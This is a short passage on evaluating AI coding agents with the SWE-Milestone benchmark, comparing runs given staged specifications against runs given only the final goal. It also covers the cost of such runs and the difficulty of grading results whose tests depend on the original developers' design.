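Evaluators can also measure how much the ready-made plan helps. Peng and colleagues suggest testing agents both with the stages given and with only the final goal. An evaluator could give some agents SWE-Milestone's specifications one at a time, and give others a description of the finished release and the same total budget. At $500 per run of the benchmark, ten runs of each version would cost about $10,000, less than half the price of one human attempt at a month-long task.

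Grading the second group would be the difficult part, because many existing tests depend on the original developers' design. The evaluator would need tests that check only how the finished software behaves, or experts to review each result.
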